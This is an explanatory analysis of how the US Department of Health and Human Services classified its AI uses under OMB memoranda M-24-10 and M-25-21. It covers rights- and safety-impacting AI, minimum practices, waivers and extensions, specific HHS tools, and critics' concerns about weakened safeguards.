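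### The "principal basis" test

In M-24-10, Young defined both categories by how an agency used AI output. AI was rights-impacting if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, and the decision or action had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services such as healthcare. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

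Young did not define "a principal basis". If a model ranks patients for a nurse's attention, whether the ranking counts as one depends on how much the nurse relies on it.

OMB also listed purposes that it presumed to be covered. The same passage on health appears in the lists for rights and for safety, and includes:

- carrying out the medical functions of devices, diagnosing patients and determining treatments;
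- assessing health risks for medicine or insurance, and the risk of addiction, suicide or violence;
- determining access to medication;
- detecting or preventing mental-health issues, and flagging patients for interventions;
- allocating care in public insurance, and controlling health-insurance costs and underwriting.

Other presumptions covered AI used in HHS's social programs and benefits to decide who is eligible for critical government services, detect fraud against those services or make recommendations about child protective actions.

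OMB presumed that AI affected rights or safety if an agency used it to "control or significantly influence" a listed outcome. The definitions were narrower, covering only AI that was a principal basis for a decision. An agency could therefore accept that a use was on OMB's list and still argue that the safeguards did not apply.

### The minimum practices

Nine practices applied to both categories. Before using the AI, an agency had to:

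- complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data;
- test it under realistic conditions;
- have an office that had not helped develop it carry out an independent evaluation.

While using the AI, the agency had to:

- monitor its performance and its effects on rights and safety;
- have people review the risks at least once a year and after significant changes, with new testing;
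- reduce any new risks, or stop using the AI if it could not reduce them enough;
- train operators, including against automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestions;
- identify decisions that needed additional human oversight;
- give public notice and describe the AI in plain language.

The agency had to meet six more requirements for rights-impacting AI. It had to assess and mitigate discrimination, consult affected communities, and keep monitoring for discrimination once the AI was in use. It also had to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, offer human review to those who contested the decision, and let people opt out in favor of a human alternative. Several of these requirements applied only where practicable, and the opt-out requirement did not apply to AI used solely against fraud.

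Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put the practices in place or stop using the AI.

### Determinations, waivers and extensions

M-24-10 gave agencies three ways to depart from these rules:

| Departure | Who decided | Effect | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | The agency's CAIO | A presumed use was not covered, so no minimum practices applied | A documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context |
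| Waiver | The agency's CAIO | A covered use could skip one or more practices | A written finding that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
| Extension | OMB | A covered use had up to one more year to comply, with no renewal | A request by October 15, 2024, with a justification, interim safeguards and a plan |

CAIOs could not delegate determinations or waivers. They had to report each one to OMB within 30 days. By December 1, 2024, and every year afterward, they also had to certify that those in force were still valid. Agencies had to publish a summary of each with its justification, or state publicly that they had none. As acting CAIO, Tripathi was responsible for this work at HHS.

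HHS's inventory page links to its inventories but not to any list of determinations or waivers. HHS last reviewed the page in January 2026, after OMB had replaced the memorandum, so it may have removed a list by then. It may also have published one elsewhere.

### One entry, step by step

The Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of HHS's Administration for Children and Families (ACF), had a backlog of notices of concern about children who had left its care. HHS's *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions* describes a tool, begun in June 2024, to help staff work through the backlog. A contractor was developing it on ACF's version of Foundry, Palantir's data platform. Commercial language models would turn the free text of each notice into structured data and recommend which notices staff should read first. HHS wrote that the AI would "not make decisions".

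HHS nevertheless classified the tool as safety-impacting, which was sensible because a notice ranked too low could leave a child in danger for longer. It could also have classified the tool as rights-impacting, since OMB presumed that recommendations about child protective actions affected rights. Because HHS chose only the safety classification, it had to follow the nine general practices but not the other six, which included those on discrimination and notice to affected people.

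The tool was still in acquisition or development when the inventory came out, so HHS had no existing use to stop at the deadline, but it needed the practices in place before staff began using the tool. Some related work had started. The developers had written prompts using mock notices, and users had tested the tool on real ones. The underlying system had a security authorization, but the privacy assessment was unfinished and staff elsewhere in HHS had only limited documentation to review.

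For every use in either category, OMB also asked whether the agency had requested an extension, completed an impact assessment and obtained an independent evaluation. HHS's web page for this entry does not include the answers.

The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry, though it may not be the same project. According to FedScoop, HHS acknowledged that OMB's rules presumed this use to be high-impact but determined that it was not, since the AI was "narrowly focused" on extracting data and checking that forms were complete. The new entry does not mention prioritization. The determination is reasonable if ACF dropped that function, but the 2024 classification was better if staff still use AI to choose which notices to read first.

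### HHS's four covered uses

ACF's other safety-impacting use involved information that a legal settlement requires Customs and Border Protection to send about children separated from their parents. The tool, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, organizes the information and checks for missing items before staff review it. HHS planned to use the data to help place children, so a mistake could matter even though the AI's task was clerical. This tool was also in acquisition or development.

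The two rights-impacting uses were at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs scholarship programs for future health workers. HHS's *Scholarship Insight* describes a generative AI program that would "do the first cut at scoring" application essays and leave the final judgment to people. *Site Application Analysis* describes a tool to help staff check which sites can employ program members. Both entries give January 2025 as the start date, a month after HHS published them.

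HHS's web pages for all four uses omit the answers about extensions and impact assessments, and none mentions a waiver. HHS probably had little need for extensions, since none of the four uses was in operation.

Elsewhere, most covered uses received extensions. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* reports that 206 of the 227 covered uses in the December 2024 data, or 91 percent, received one. Agencies most often sought more time for independent evaluations, mitigation of emerging risks and impact assessments. Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, wrote that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent, and that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases". The figures are compatible, because an extension could be for a single practice and agencies had two months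 after the request deadline to complete outstanding work. But "select cases" understates how common extensions were. HHS's four uses are too few for either set of figures to show how it performed.

### Why the share was so low

OMB's data of January 23, 2025 list 1.5 percent of HHS's AI uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, compared with 16 percent (351 of 2,133) across government. HHS was less unusual than this comparison suggests, because two departments accounted for most of the government-wide total. Veterans Affairs had 145 covered uses, almost two thirds of the December total, and Justice's data, added later, included another 124. Excluding those two departments and HHS, the share was 5.6 percent. At that rate HHS would have had about 15 covered uses. The Department of the Interior reported none among its 180 uses.

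All four of HHS's covered uses were at an early stage, and HHS classified none of its 104 uses in operation and maintenance as affecting rights or safety. Agencies had to classify both planned and active uses, so the early stage of the four doesn't explain the low share.

The research exclusion, which covered medical AI that NIH was only studying, may explain more. It would lower HHS's share only if the excluded uses were riskier on average than the listed ones, and readers can't check this from the inventory because it omits the excluded uses.

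The kind of work HHS does probably explains some of the difference from Veterans Affairs. Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, while HHS mostly pays for care, regulates it and funds research. M-24-10 did not require agencies to impose the practices on recipients of federal financial assistance, so AI that a hospital or state program used with HHS money could fall outside the count. But HHS itself also makes decisions about benefits and children, so this does not explain all of the difference.

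Some low-risk classifications may be correct under the "principal basis" test, and CAIO determinations may have removed other uses from the count. The public cannot distinguish either group from mistakes using the 2024 classifications, because all three would appear as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting.

HHS may have under-classified some of its AI. ICTworks' *US Federal AI Inventory Analysis* (2026) lists CMS's Fraud Prevention System models as in operation but not designated as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. OMB presumed that AI for detecting fraudulent use of government services affected rights, so HHS needed a determination to exclude the models. Tripathi may have made one, but without a published list of determinations, outsiders cannot tell whether HHS documented an exception or overlooked the models.

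Agencies also seem to have set different thresholds. The Department of Housing and Urban Development classified the use of Google Translate on its public website as both rights-impacting and safety-impacting, according to FedScoop's *HHS reports 66% increase in AI uses as agencies release inventories*. The council was a natural place for CAIOs to compare such judgments, but no known record shows that they did.

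### What changed with high-impact AI

M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, but kept the core of the test. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB still presumes that AI used for certain purposes, including some medical ones, is high-impact, but agencies can still determine that a particular use is not.

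The memorandum replaces the nine and six minimum practices with seven. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance and adverse effects, train users, and provide human oversight. They must also give affected people access to human review and appeal where appropriate, and consult users and the public. Independent review is now part of the impact assessment.

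In M-25-21, OMB dropped M-24-10's separate practices on assessing and mitigating discrimination, notifying people of adverse decisions and offering an opt-out. Civil rights remain part of the impact assessment and monitoring, and the laws against discrimination still apply. But M-25-21 has no instruction as specific as the earlier requirement that agencies look for disparities between demographic groups and correct them.

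Vought also wanted agency heads to be able to delegate accountability for accepting risk to "appropriate officials throughout the agency". Under M-24-10, by contrast, determinations and waivers had to stay with the CAIO.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memorandum, to apply the practices to high-impact AI or stop using it.

### Two high-impact uses in 2025

HHS's 2025 inventory lists none of the four uses from 2024 as high-impact. HHS determined that the family-separation tool was not high-impact, for much the same reason it gave for the similar notice-of-concern entry. The two HRSA projects were still in pre-deployment, and HHS did not list them as presumed high-impact. That omission is harder to defend for the essay tool, because a first score could strongly influence who receives a scholarship.

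The two uses that HHS did classify as high-impact were new to the category. ACF planned to use computer vision to confirm the identity of adults applying to care for children in the refugee office's custody. CMS listed iVeri-Fi, a tool that applies identity-proofing rules to make an "adjudication decision", a term HHS did not explain.

HHS listed iVeri-Fi as pre-deployment, but wrote in the same entry that a contractor began using it in 2024 and that it was already part of a support system for eligibility workers. If it was already in use, the April 2026 deadline applied to it. It may also have belonged among the covered uses in 2024, because M-24-10 applied to AI used on an agency's behalf, but none of the four covered uses that year came from CMS.

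Government Executive counted 445 high-impact uses reported by agencies in 2025, about 12 percent of all reported AI uses. FedScoop put the share at 59 percent at Veterans Affairs, 36 percent at Justice and 23 percent at Homeland Security. At HHS it was less than half a percent. NASA had only one high-impact use among 425, but its work has less to do with individual people's health and benefits than HHS's does.

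Unlike the 2024 classifications, the 2025 data can be used to test how much of the gap comes from HHS determining that uses presumed to be high-impact were not. HHS listed 13 such uses. Reversing all of those determinations would raise its high-impact total to 15, or 3.4 percent of its inventory, so they explain only a small part of the gap. Most of it comes from HHS's earlier decisions that more than 400 uses did not fall under OMB's presumptions at all. Many of those decisions must be right, since the inventory includes many chatbots and document-search tools, but the HRSA entries suggest that some deserve another look.

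Little is known about compliance since then. HHS is not known to have announced that it met the April deadline, granted a waiver or stopped using any AI because of the rules. It had planned to finish its waiver procedure by the end of September 2026, almost six months after the deadline. HealthLeaders found that HHS's early 2026 data release left questions unanswered about appeals, public feedback and monitoring for adverse impacts. HHS also did not answer FedScoop's detailed questions about how it classified its uses of AI.

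### Lighter rules or lost safeguards

Vought argued for lighter rules so that agencies could remove unnecessary bureaucracy and match their risk practices to the risk of each use. The extensions give this argument some support. If agencies needed more time for 91 percent of covered uses, the original practices were hard to apply in eight months. A long checklist can also delay a useful tool or encourage officials to avoid the label that triggers the checklist.

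But many of those extensions were for impact assessments and independent evaluations, which M-25-21 largely kept, so they are better evidence that agencies needed time than that they needed fewer safeguards. The burden on HHS was also small. Its AI inventory grew by two thirds in 2024, but only four uses fell under the stricter rules, and none of them were in operation. Lighter rules also did not make HHS more willing to apply the label, since the number of labeled uses fell from four to two as the inventory grew.

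Critics argue that people affected by HHS's AI have lost protection. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the margin for error was "extremely low" for tools affecting children separated from their parents. Anex-Ries also questioned whether HHS was interpreting "a principal basis" faithfully or using it to avoid safeguards, and noted that the justifications were only two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that outsiders cannot check agencies' full analyses because agencies do not publish them.

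The rules still require human review and appeal, and according to its inventories, HHS had no covered AI in operation from which to remove safeguards. In future uses, though, a right to appeal will help less if nobody has to tell the person that AI contributed to the decision. The larger loss of safeguards at HHS came from reclassification, which both memoranda allowed. Once HHS determines that a use is not high-impact, none of the minimum practices OMB kept applies to it.

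HHS's reading may also become more common. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM considers AI that helps evaluate job applicants likely to fall outside the stricter category. This reasoning assumes that people make the real decision, which requires staff with enough time to disagree with the AI. HHS had thousands fewer employees in early 2026 than a year before, and it cited a personnel shortage as a reason for the notice-of-concern backlog. Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture used that word to describe human oversight of AI there. If HHS's reviewers are similarly short of time, an output that HHS classified as merely helpful could become the principal basis for a decision without any change to the software or its inventory entry.
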